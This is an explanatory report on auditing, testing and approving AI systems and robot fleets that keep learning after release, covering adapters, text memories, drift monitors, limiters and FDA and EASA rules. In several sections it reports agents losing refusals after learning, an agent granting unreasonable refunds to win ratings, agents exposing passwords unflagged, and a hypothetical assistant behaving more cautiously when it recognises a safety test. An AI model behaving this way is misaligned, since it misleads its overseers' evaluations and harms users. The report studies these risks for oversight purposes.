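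*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends pooled learning to 96 robots and needs less human help. The robots imitate successful attempts from anywhere in the fleet, and the system uses the moments before a failure to decide which successes to practise most. People only reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or failure. The success rate for packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3–99.2% of trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. This is encouraging because in *SPACE* a policy trained on one arm mostly failed on the other. Training on data from many robots may help a policy work on new ones.

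Central learning gives the auditor a single sequence of versions to follow, though it may be very long. Robots can also run different versions at once, since each updates when it is ready. *Learning from Fleet Experience* handles this by attaching the policy version to every set of actions the central computer sends to a robot. To undo an update, the operator sends out an earlier version. The operator must also remove the data that caused the fault, or the learner may learn it again.

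### The case for letting units differ

A central update can spread a fault to every unit as quickly as it spreads an improvement. In an eight-hour run of Wang and colleagues' system, a new policy typically reached a robot 38 seconds after publication, and 99% of deliveries took 55 seconds or less.

Suppose that one update in 1,000 contains a serious fault. If the warehouse company sends the same new adapter to all 2,000 robots every night, the whole fleet becomes faulty about once in three years. If each robot makes its own update, about two robots become faulty every night. The average number of robots receiving a faulty update is the same, but a warehouse can work around two bad robots, not 2,000. People will notice a fleet-wide failure within minutes, though, while two faulty robots may go unnoticed for weeks as more become faulty.

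This calculation assumes that local faults are independent, which is only partly true. Local learning confines a fault caused by one robot's bad data to that robot, but it does not protect against a fault in the release or the update rule, which all the robots share. If a supplier introduces a reflective tape that the update rule handles badly, all 2,000 robots may learn the wrong lesson in the same week, each in a slightly different form. The company would then have 2,000 versions of the same fault to correct. Sending each central update to a small group of robots first gives much of the protection of local learning without making the robots diverge.

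Local conditions are a better reason for local learning. *OpenBot-Fleet* (Müller, Brahmbhatt and colleagues, 2024) collected data with 72 small wheeled robots in people's homes and trained a policy to drive to a chosen point. The policy succeeded 60% of the time in environments it had not seen, and 82.5% of the time after further learning in those environments. Experience of a place helped, but the robots shared one policy, so the result does not show that each place needs its own weights.

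A shared policy can adapt to differences that the robot can sense. AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the company's account of the same project, gives the example of a robot trained in a laboratory that encounters a higher counter and a transparent cocktail shaker in a customer's kitchen. The robot can see both, so one policy can learn to handle them. But a shared policy cannot adapt when two sites need different actions for the same input. For example, the camera image doesn't show whether a customer wants fragile goods on top or in a separate box. A loose cable that the robot cannot sense causes the same problem. In such cases, the unit needs something specific to it, such as a line of text or a changed weight.

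### Text memories and weight changes

A text memory gives the model extra input without changing the weights the maker tested. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* lists both the user memories of chat assistants and the instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, that coding agents load in each session. For a warehouse robot, a note might record that pallets in aisle 9 arrive with loose straps.

Lessons stored as text are easier to audit, because an auditor can correct one line without changing the rest. A weight update mixes all of the night's lessons into the same numbers, so removing one usually means going back to an earlier snapshot and training again without it. With text, all units of a release also keep the same weights, so a tester can copy a suspicious note into any of them and observe its effect. Companies that start with text may stay with it, because once they have built tools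 to search, share and correct notes, weight updates would have to bring a larger benefit to make switching worthwhile.

A readable note can still have effects that are hard to predict. A reminder to finish orders before the truck leaves, for example, might lead a robot to skip a slow check. Many systems choose notes by numerical similarity, which makes it hard to explain why they chose one note over another. The model may also act on a note without mentioning it in its reasoning. An auditor therefore needs both the notes and a record of which ones were in the input when the unit acted. Deleting a note may not remove its lesson, because the unit may already have copied that lesson into a newer note.

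Researchers disagree about whether a machine can learn enough through text alone. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that open-ended continual learning is impossible without weight changes, although a machine with a narrow job may not need it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) developed a method in which a second model studies examples, answers and rewards, then rewrites the first model's instructions. People can read the resulting strategies, but Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that the method does not match reinforcement learning on the weights, and that one set of instructions may be too small to hold every useful strategy.

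A unit can run out of space for its notes within months. Suppose a model can read one million tokens (pieces of words) at a time and needs half of that for its current work. A unit that writes 5,000 tokens of notes a day fills the other half in 100 days. After that, it has to compress the notes, which can lose details, or search them, which can miss the right one.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared document search with facts written into the weights, using questions about little-known subjects. Search did better when the model received whole documents. When the documents were split into pieces, as is usual in products, search became less accurate, while the knowledge in the weights was unaffected. The paper still recommends search for facts that change often.

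Whether a robot should store what it learns as a written note or as a change to its weights probably depends on whether it is learning a fact or a skill. A note can hold a delivery time or a maximum grip force, but hardly everything that lets a robot recognise a damp carton that is about to tear. The warehouse company could reasonably keep customer preferences and site facts in text, and allow weight changes only for seeing and gripping.

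### Local adapters

An adapter is the smallest of the weight-based options. The large model stays fixed, so removing the adapter restores the released model exactly. Training can also focus on one difficult part of a job. The robotics company Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that uses a screwdriver and retrains only how it aligns the screwdriver with the screw. This could take hours or even minutes of data, and the training could run on the robot during deployment.

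Each warehouse robot's adapter has one million parameters, which take up about 2 megabytes at two bytes each. Its small size does not limit its effect on behaviour, and nobody can tell what that effect is by reading the parameters, so an auditor has to test the adapter together with the model it modifies. The designer can make this easier by limiting when the adapter is active. If the robot switches it on only while gripping, the adapter cannot directly affect how the robot drives, and the auditor can concentrate on gripping.

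Removing the adapter undoes everything the unit has learned with it, including the useful lessons. To undo only last week's learning, the operator needs a snapshot taken just before that week began.

### Learning inside the rounding interval

In-cell learning allows a model to change while the released file stays the same. Makers often compress a model by storing each weight as one of 16 four-bit codes, with a shared scale for each block of weights. Many exact values round to the same code. Liu and colleagues call the interval of such values a cell, and they let learning move a weight only within its cell.

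Suppose the neighbouring stored values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Every number between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20, so the unit can use 0.23 as its weight and still round back to the released value. In general the weight in use is

w = ŵ + M · tanh(u),

where ŵ is the released value, u is the quantity that training changes, and M is the distance from ŵ to the nearer edge of the cell, less a margin of 1% of the cell's width. Here M is 0.049. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, w stays between 0.151 and 0.249 whatever the training does. The values of u for a whole layer come from two small matrices in a separate file. Deleting that file restores the release. To check that an update has respected the limits, an auditor rounds all the weights with the original scales and compares the codes.

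In the main experiment, a language model with about eight billion weights learned six sets of 500 facts, one after another, in training that also repeated material from earlier sets. At the end of two runs, the model's recall of the worst-remembered earlier set was 94.0% and 92.8% of what it had been when that set was new. All 6.9 billion weights that the method could change rounded to the expected codes after every set.

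But the model became much worse at learning new facts. In the first run, recall of a newly taught set fell from 0.761 for the first set to 0.376 for the sixth. In the second run, it fell from 0.818 to 0.447. The high retention figures are therefore percentages of an initial recall that shrank with each run's later sets. They also depend on repeating earlier sets. In a smaller model, the first set ended at 84.9% of its original recall with repetition and at 16.7% without it.

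The cells also fill up, so after every second set the researchers rounded the current weights to new codes. This made room for more learning but changed about a third of the codes. The result is a new file that needs its own tests. An operator can then return to the original release only if they kept a copy.

The cell limit keeps the released file recoverable but does not make the model's behaviour noticeably safer. With the limit, the model lost 13.7 points on a test of everyday reasoning over the six sets, 8.2 of them after the first set. A model trained without the limit lost about as much and learned slightly more, but by the sixth set 29% of its weights had left their cells, so rounding no longer gave back the released file.

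Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim that tests of the release apply to the updated model, because it is a different function and its performance on unrelated text changes as it learns. An auditor can still compare the updated model with the fixed release and restore that release exactly. The experiments also cover only facts, so the method remains untested for skills such as gripping.

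Combining updates from several units is harder still. When the researchers added together two updates trained separately on different subjects, a smaller model retained 86.6% recall. With four updates recall fell to 50.7%, and with eight to 2.4%. A company with 2,000 robots therefore cannot simply add their updates together, but it can avoid this problem by pooling the robots' experience and training one policy on it.

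### Full local weight updates

Letting a unit change all its weights gives it the most freedom to learn, but it can also damage abilities it seldom uses. Each unit becomes a separate model, with no fixed part that an auditor could rely on. If the robot's model has three billion weights at two bytes each, a snapshot takes 6 gigabytes, 3,000 times as much as the adapter. Snapshots of the whole fleet would take 12 terabytes each night.

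There is little evidence that a machine with a narrow job needs full local updates. Even the central learner in *Learning while Deploying* kept most of the policy fixed once the robots were working, partly to preserve what the model had learned about images and language. An operator considering full local updates could first test a pooled policy, local adapters and full updates on matched groups of robots to see whether more local learning improves the work.

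### Staying close to the release

A designer can combine any form of weight learning with a pull towards the release, which keeps chance differences between units from growing without limit. The fixed reference policy in *Learning while Deploying* has this function. The method aims for a policy in which

probability of a movement ∝ its probability under the reference × exp(Q/λ),

where Q is the critic's rating and λ, set to 2, controls the strength of the pull. If ratings run from 0 to 1, training can raise the odds of the best-rated movement against the worst-rated by a factor of at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. A movement that the reference would never make keeps a probability of zero. But a robot that makes a new choice every second makes 300 of them in a five-minute task, so small shifts can still change the outcome considerably. The formula also describes the target of training, which a real network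 reaches only approximately.

The limit on how far learning may move a unit should be measured from the release, so that the unit always stays within a distance d of it. If the limit is instead measured from the previous night's state, the unit can move d every night and end the year 365d from the release.

What the designer holds in place also matters. In-cell learning keeps every weight close to its released value, yet the model lost many points on a reasoning test. Liu and colleagues also trained updates to leave the model's answers to unrelated text unchanged. For two updates on different subjects, this raised recall after merging from 67.1% to 86.6%. A warehouse company could similarly penalise an adapter for changing the robot's response to a fixed set of ordinary scenes.

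Scheduled resets are a simpler limit. The operator returns each unit to the release after a set number of nights, whether or not anything seems wrong. In the one-parameter model with no pull, the typical gap between two units reaches 27 times one night's noise after a year. With a reset every 30 nights, it never exceeds about 8 times that noise. If the company spreads the resets over the month, it resets 66 or 67 robots each night and always has some recently reset robots to compare with the others.

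A reset also erases each robot's useful lessons. The company can reduce this loss by collecting lessons that helped at many sites and training them into the next release before the reset. Text notes can survive a reset, but any mistaken notes would survive too.

### Safety functions outside the learned part

Some functions should never change with experience. For a warehouse robot, these include the emergency stop, the speed limit near people and the maximum grip force. Wang and colleagues state that their learning method does not explicitly model execution safety, so a fleet using it would need separate safeguards.

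The usual arrangement is a fixed limiter between the learned policy and the motors. If the policy outputs a grip force of 60 newtons and the limit is 40, the motors receive a command for 40. This holds for every learned state, so one thorough test of the limiter covers all 730,000 states the fleet passes through in a year. The robots of Müller and colleagues divide their hardware in a similar way, with a phone running the navigation policy and a separate microcontroller controlling the motors and monitoring the bump sensors. These were cheap research robots, not certified safety systems, but they show that the separation need not be expensive.

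The limiter's inputs must also be separate from the learned state. If the speed limit depends on a camera model that recognises people, and the nightly update can change that model, the speed limit is still part of the learned state. The limiter needs its own sensors or a frozen detector, and the update rule must have no permission to write to it.

A limiter can prevent only the hazards that it can measure. It can stop a robot from squeezing too hard, but it cannot detect that the robot has put a sack of rice on top of a glass jar. The policy may also come to depend on the limiter. If the limiter always cuts a 60-newton command to 40, the policy gets no feedback that would teach it a gentler grip, and the robot may break things if a technician later raises the limit. Recording how often the limiter intervenes on each robot would reveal this dependence early.

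## Testing before release what units may become

A fixed limiter can cap a robot's grip force in every learned state, but most of a robot's behavior has no such cap. To find out how nightly updates might change that behavior, the maker has to test states that no unit has reached yet.

Fazl Barez's article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain why testing only before release is not enough. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. Then it learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and because most of these users turn out to be legitimate, the update rule makes CodeBot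 refuse less often. CodeBot may also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one. The original test results no longer describe CodeBot, even though nobody has attacked it.

Barez says that such an evaluation has a half-life. Repeating it on a unit that is still learning makes the test questions part of the unit's experience. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, makes the same point and adds that current evaluations cost too much to run continually. Testing a copy with learning switched off keeps the questions out of the unit's experience but does not solve the cost problem. How often the maker must pay for a new test depends on how quickly the old results expire, which several experiments have measured.

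### Safety lost in training runs

The oldest evidence comes from single fine-tuning runs. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues (2023), among others, for the finding that 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful answers on average after training on general-purpose instructions. These experiments don't show how the damage develops over months of updates.

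Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, studied a case closer to that of a unit that updates repeatedly. They trained two open language models on three harmless tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task produced an adapter, which they merged into the model before the next task. They tried all six orders and gave every resulting model 240 harmful requests.

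Llama-3-8B complied with 5.8% of the harmful requests before training, and its copies complied with 19.6% to 52.1% after learning from the same data in different orders. Mistral-7B went from 52.1% to between 57.9% and 76.2%. When the science questions came first, they raised Llama's rate to only 10.4%, but the two orders that ended with them finished at an average of 47.7%. A maker who tested each kind of training separately could therefore miss most of the damage. Most orders ran only once, so chance may account for part of the spread.

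The researchers then mixed 500 stored safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. In one version, the model trained on supplied answers, which were refusals for the harmful requests and helpful replies for the harmless ones. In another, a penalty kept the model's output on those examples close to the original model's. The table gives averages over three of the orders. The harmless requests resembled harmful ones.

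| Training | Mistral complies with harmful requests | Mistral refuses harmless requests | Llama complies with harmful requests | Llama refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and penalty | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
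| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the tasks alone made both models less likely to refuse requests, whether harmful or harmless. The penalty, a form of the pull towards the release, preserved each original model's faults along with its strengths. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused most of the harmless ones. Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between the methods, so a maker who checked only whether the model did its job would have missed the changes in how often it refused.

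Barez hopes that evaluators will one day be able to check the internal mechanisms behind a safety behaviour, which might take fewer resources than testing the behaviour and give earlier warning. But in experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, an inspector who checked only that the original mechanism was intact would have ranked the training methods wrongly. They tracked a direction in each model's internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusal. In Mistral, training on supplied answers moved this direction much further than the penalty did, yet the model complied with far fewer harmful requests. In Llama, removing the direction after such training eliminated only 6% of refusals, so the model was mostly refusing by some other means.

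### Safety lost while agents work

Other experiments come closer to per-unit learning because the agent learns from its own tasks, as a deployed unit would. All of them took place in laboratories, and in most, the weights stayed fixed and only the agent's stored memories changed.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of software problems and save the strategies it found. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the three rounds, but only 54.4% afterwards, with the saved strategies in its input. Adding an instruction to treat the strategies only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

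They also followed two learning systems over time. The first, a language model that retrained its own weights on problems it had set itself, was tested every ten steps for 200 training steps, and its safety declined gradually. The second, a customer-service agent with a memory, dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and answered ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it learned to associate refunds with good ratings. This was one run with a small test, but it shows that the term half-life can mislead, because a test result may stay accurate for weeks and then become wrong within a day.

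Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested agents, built on seven models, that saved lessons from harmless web or household tasks. With these lessons, the agent based on GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful browser tasks, up from 37%. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, it carried out 38%, so longer input alone did not explain the rise. In household tests repeated every 20 steps, safety fell early and did not recover, and it declined further in a longer experiment of more than 800 steps. Safety probably fell because the lessons describe how to finish a task but seldom when to stop. Adding examples of refusal to the memory helped, but the agents then also refused harmless tasks.

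A rising number of incidents may have a cause other than learning. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 real messages from the energy company Enron in the period before its collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

The researchers therefore kept the test fixed and varied only the memory. They generated histories of about 4,000 interactions each for a medical practice and a university registrar, and took a snapshot of the assistant's memory every 200 interactions. They then gave the assistant the same 40 requests with each snapshot, without letting it save anything from them. They counted an unsafe response as a violation only if an assistant without memory answered the same request safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored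 memory.

Memory designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of 30–50%, while a design that favoured recent material mostly stayed at 10–20%. These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused violations in a pilot run. With randomly chosen requests, violation rates rose in the same way but were lower.

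In a second experiment, even unrelated memories had an effect. Agents for software developers had a note in memory describing a workflow that could expose a password. As the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, harmless notes, the agents exposed passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and software, and no agent ever flagged the problem.

### Simulating the months in advance

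Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running many copies of the release through long simulated histories in parallel before any customer receives one. At regular intervals, the evaluators suspend learning and test each copy. They use the results to map the range of behaviour that units may develop and to train a monitor that forecasts how a particular unit's behaviour will change.

The simulated experience can come from a script, from simulated users and surroundings that react to the system, or from the system's own choice of what to do next. A script makes it easy to repeat a condition exactly, but it can't respond to the system's actions. The warehouse company would need all three sources, because its robots' actions affect what they meet next. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) warns that a robot able to choose some of its tasks may score well by avoiding situations where it would fail,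 so the evaluators should also record which tasks each robot avoids.

Suppose the company simulates 50 robots for 180 nights each:

| Conditions | Robots | What they experience |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | Goods, orders and faults sampled from records of existing warehouses |
| Unusual | 12 | A worn gripper, a month of a single product, a sudden change of packaging |
| Hostile | 8 | Workers who mark careless picks as successes, and packages designed to teach bad habits |

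Testing each robot at the start and then every ten nights gives 19 tests per robot and 950 in total. For each test, the evaluators copy the robot's learned state, test the copy with learning off and then delete it, so the robot cannot learn from the test. They measure how often the copy drops or damages goods, and behaviour that the nightly training does not reward, such as whether the copy calls for help when a shelf is overfull.

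Some correct answers will differ between sites, because the robots are supposed to adapt. For such cases, Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between answers instead of the answers themselves. For example, a robot should respond to a person in the aisle the same way under warm and cold lamps, whatever it has learned about packing. Nobody has yet applied the method to systems that keep learning.

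The experiment also needs a frozen robot in each condition as a control, to show how much of any decline comes from harder goods, which was the problem with the Enron emails. The company should also run some robots twice with the same goods in the same order, changing only the random choices. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends such repeated runs to establish how much behaviour normally varies before anyone calls a change drift.

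Suppose 29 of the 30 ordinary robots stay within acceptable limits, but one learns to force boxes into full shelves. The evaluators can find the interval in which the habit appeared, replay those ten nights and change the update rule. They then have to rerun all 50 robots, because the new rule may have faults of its own.

### Training a monitor to forecast drift

The same 950 tests provide training data for the monitor. Each example pairs a robot's current state and upcoming work with the result of its next test. The monitor might estimate the probability that a robot will damage more than 2% of its goods ten nights from now. Its estimates should be calibrated, so that this level of damage occurs in about one in ten of the cases where it gives a probability of 10%. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want the monitor to report when a robot is becoming hard to predict or its recent experience looks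 like an attack.

If the company trains the monitor on 40 robots and keeps ten to check it, the monitor has 40 × 18 = 720 examples, but they come from only 40 histories. Perhaps only one of these contains the habit of forcing boxes, and a monitor can't learn much about a fault from a single case. The hostile robots will supply more failures, but these may look different from those that arise in normal work.

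Existing monitors forecast much less than two weeks ahead. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour will change as evidence accumulates within its context window. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the memories an assistant has just retrieved and predicts whether its next answer will contain a violation. It caught 97% of violations in the medical setting and 98% in the university one, but its other scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false. That could be acceptable if a warning only makes the assistant answer without its memory, but it would be expensive if every warning took a robot out of service.

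### What fifty simulated robots can miss

Fifty robots is a small sample for a fleet of 2,000. In the earlier example, 4% of the robots permanently abandoned a good grip after two unlucky attempts. A simulation of 30 robots would miss that fault with probability 0.96³⁰ ≈ 29%. If none of the 30 ordinary robots develops any fault, the company can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 9.5% of such robots would, or 190 in the fleet. To lower that limit to two robots, the company would have to simulate about 3,000 without a fault. These figures assume that the simulated work matches the real work.

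Pacchiardi and colleagues describe such permanent habits as attractors, which are states that nearby states move towards and that a unit may be unable to escape. Testers can find a new attractor in a single run, but they can't prove that none remain, however many runs they do. Attackers make this worse because they can search for the rare experience that leads a unit into an attractor. The eight hostile robots therefore show what certain attacks can do, but they can't be used to estimate how often attacks will succeed.

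Units may also influence one another. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports experiments in which deviant behaviour spread between agents that imitated each other. If robots in the same warehouse can learn from one another's actions, the company has to simulate them in groups.

Some trajectories may be unpredictable in principle, because tiny differences between units can grow. This is a greater problem for the monitor than for the map, because the company may be able to predict that about 4% of robots will abandon the good grip without knowing which ones. The repeated runs show how serious the problem is in practice. If two runs with identical goods end far apart, no forecast for a single robot can be more precise than that gap.

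Simulated use also lacks real history. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Alex Mallen accepts that evaluators may be able to build synthetic memories as large as real ones, but doubts that they can reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form over months of actual work. The article adds that companies may skip such simulation and hope that the results of ordinary tests still apply.

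Al-Tawaha and colleagues provide some evidence on this. When they shuffled the interactions completely, most of the rise in violations remained, so the content of the memories mattered more than the order of events. However, one design, which arranges memories in a tree, produced far fewer violations after shuffling. Violation rates were lower with the real Enron emails than with the synthetic histories, but the memory designs ranked in the same order. Synthetic memories may therefore be good enough for choosing between designs but less reliable for estimating how often a fault will occur. The experiments don't settle Mallen's objection, which is about answers that affect later messages, because the assistant's answers did not affect which messages came next.

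The warehouse company could measure this error directly. Before release, it could let 20 real robots learn under supervision in its own warehouse for three months and compare them with simulated robots that do the same work. If the real robots fall outside the range on the map, the simulation leaves out something important.

A system that recognises a test can make any of these results look too good. With a picking robot, the likely cause is that the test scenes look different from its simulated work, so a habit it learned there may not appear in the tests. Drawing the test scenes from that work reduces this risk, as does comparing the damage rates in the tests and at work. A capable language model might recognise the whole simulation as artificial. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn evaluators to expect such strategic behaviour but do not say how to rule it out.

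### Replies to these objections

Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that nobody yet knows how common or severe these obstacles are in real systems. They want evaluators to start by collecting evidence on today's agents, and developers to prefer designs that are easy to evaluate. They answer the objection that output filters are enough by arguing that a learning system may develop behaviour that its filters miss or catch too late. They concede that a general-purpose learning system without these obstacles may be impossible to build, and that developers are free to ignore their advice.

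One recommended design is a contractive update rule, which shrinks differences between states, as the pull towards the release does. This makes trajectories more predictable, but not necessarily safe. If the training data push every robot towards the same bad habit, a contractive rule will reliably produce that habit in all of them.

They also suggest limiting a unit's experience to the period for which forecasts work. The scheduled resets described earlier do this. If every robot returns to the release after 30 nights, the company no longer needs to know what happens after 180. The same simulation then contains six 30-night histories for each robot, or 180 for the 30 ordinary ones. If none of these shows a fault, the 95% limit on the chance of a fault falls from 9.5% per robot over 180 nights to about 1.7% per robot over each 30-night period. The histories are not fully independent, because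 each robot stays at one site, and notes that survive a reset would weaken the argument further.

Another suggestion is a circuit breaker, which pauses learning or rolls it back when the monitor can no longer predict a unit's behavior. The breaker depends on the monitor detecting when its predictions fail, so the company should test it with simulated robots whose experience differs from anything in the monitor's training data.

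In an outside assessment, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, researchers at Aether recommend the proposal as a research direction but say they have not thought enough about whether the obstacles can be overcome.

### Tests built so far

No published test yet includes the whole procedure. The experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues comes closest. It uses long histories, fixed tests on snapshots and a control without memory, but it covers only stored text, and its simulated users do not react to the assistant. The customer-service experiment by Shao and colleagues had simulated customers who reacted, but it followed only one agent.

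Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, added a systematic search for failures. Their benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant that can rewrite its own instructions, memory procedures or tools. After a series of ordinary tasks, they switch learning off and run safety tests on both the assistant and a copy that never learned. The search keeps adjusting the tasks to find cases in which only the learner fails. It found such cases for all three models tested and all three kinds of change. This proves that the failures exist but not that they are common. The researchers also note that the same task can lead to different updates in different runs, or to none, so it makes sense to test many copies.

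*SEABench* uses short sequences, and work on longer periods has only begun. *Emergence World* (2026) presents a platform for running groups of agents for weeks or months, and lists as an open question whether early observation can predict their later behaviour. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey published in October, found that most benchmarks still examine only one part of the process and that tests based on natural streams of use remain incomplete. It suggests running a safety test, letting the system resume learning for a fixed number of updates, and then repeating the test. Published results of this kind are hard to find for robots that retrain their own weights, so the warehouse company would have to build its own simulation.

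## Getting approval for a product that will change

In medicine, aviation and parts of the machinery market, a regulator or an independent assessor has to examine a product before it goes on sale, and the approval normally covers one version. A robot that adapts locally departs from that version on its first night. If each robot's learned state needed a new approval every night, the company would have to file 730,000 applications a year for its 2,000 warehouse robots.

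Aviation authorities approve only models that have stopped learning. Medical regulators increasingly approve a plan for future changes along with the product. European machinery law permits learning but forbids learned changes that could create a hazard.

### Aviation keeps models frozen

An aviation authority certifies the design of an aircraft type, and each aircraft must conform to that design before it may fly. If a model learned separately on each aircraft, the aircraft would come to differ from the certified design and from one another.

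*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers models that developers train on the ground and freeze before approval. It excludes learning in operation. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE drew the same boundary in their work on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Under EASA's method, the developer collects evidence about the training data, the training process and the finished model, then shows that the installed version behaves like the one it tested. If the weights changed in service, this evidence would describe an earlier version of the model.

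EASA is now writing rules based on the concept paper, according to *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, its terms of reference for the work. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and that EASA planned a second for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. Makers can still pool recordings from aircraft in service and retrain on the ground, but each new version needs approval.

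### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to require a new submission for every significant change to a medical device. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can make the planned changes without a new submission.

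FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The maker lists the changes it intends to make, describes how it will develop, test and install each one, and assesses their benefits and risks, both individually and together. It must set the pass criteria in advance. If an update fails them and the maker cannot resolve the problem, the maker records the failure and does not install the update.

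The maker should also state whether each change will be fully automatic or involve a person, and whether it will be the same on all devices or vary by hospital or patient. For local changes, the plan should describe the conditions that justify them. It should also give the expected frequency of updates, which can range from once a year or less to continuous. The FDA's scheme could therefore cover a device that retrains itself at each hospital.

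Other parts of the guidance make such a device hard to authorise. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the changes must stay within the device's original intended use. It says automatic changes add complexity, suggests makers set boundaries for them, and recommends that makers discuss them with the agency before applying. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission, and selling a device that departs from its plan can lead to seizure or an injunction.

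In a hypothetical example in the guidance, software recommends ventilator settings. The maker retrains it for patients with a particular disorder, tests it as planned and installs the new version only at the hospitals concerned. The maker doesn't need to make a new submission. If it has to use a different method from the planned one to establish the correct answers for its tests, however, it does need a new submission, even though the plan included the change to the software. The maker does the retraining in both cases, so the example shows local adaptation but not automatic learning.

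The FDA issued the current version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), makers must still specify whether changes are automatic or manual, whether they are global or local, and how often they may occur.

The warehouse company does not need the FDA's permission, but it could use the same format for its robots:

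| Part of the plan | Entry for the warehouse robots |
|---|---|
| What may change | The adapter's one million parameters, which are active only during gripping |
| Who makes the change | The update rule, automatically, every night |
| Where it applies | On one robot only, because goods and gripper wear differ |
| How to test it | Run the new adapter on stored scenes with learning off |
| When to accept it | Success is at most one point below last night's version and at most two points below the release |
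| What to do if it fails | Keep last night's adapter and record the failure |

### Why a new version needs two comparisons

The acceptance rule in this table follows the FDA's recommendation to compare each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. Each comparison catches a fault that the other can miss.

Suppose the release succeeds in 95% of test picks, and the company accepts any update that is at most one point worse than the version before it. Ten updates could lower the success rate to 85%, even though each one passed. The second condition in the table would stop the decline at 93%.

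Comparing an update only with the release would miss a sudden drop in performance. If a robot has improved to 99% over several months and one update takes it down to 93%, it is still within two points of the release. But the warehouse now has seven failures per hundred picks instead of one, and its staff may have stopped checking that robot's work. The comparison with the previous version would block this update.

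Statisticians call the slow decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may only have to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon simulated policies for approving a series of updates to medical software. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that did not limit the rate of wrong approvals. Two policies with such a limit controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

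Wrong approvals occur because every test uses a limited number of cases. Suppose the company wants no more than a 5% chance of accepting an update that is a full point worse, and at least an 80% chance of accepting one that is just as good. If it tests the two versions on separate picks, with a success rate of 95%, it needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 5,900 picks for each version.

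Testing both versions on the same stored scenes requires fewer scenes. If exactly one version is right on 2% of the scenes, the number needed falls to 2.487² × 0.02 / 0.01² ≈ 1,240. In a large fleet, some harmful updates will still pass. If 1% of the robots each night produce an update that is one percentage point worse, 20 such updates are tested and on average one passes.

Testing on the same scenes every night also gradually inflates the scores, because it selects for adapters that happen to do well on those scenes. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this bias.

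A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that the earlier controls on bio-creep work only if the source of the data doesn't change, which is rarely true in hospitals and warehouses. A robot's success rate may fall in December because the goods are harder to grip, so the company should run the old and new versions on the same current scenes rather than compare a December score with one from June.

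Local adaptation makes adequate testing harder still. The FDA says test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. This helps to show that a device works anywhere, but a local change only has to work at one site and may make the device worse elsewhere. The maker therefore also needs test cases from the site the change is meant for. A hospital that sees 200 suitable patients a year would take about six years to collect 1,240 cases.

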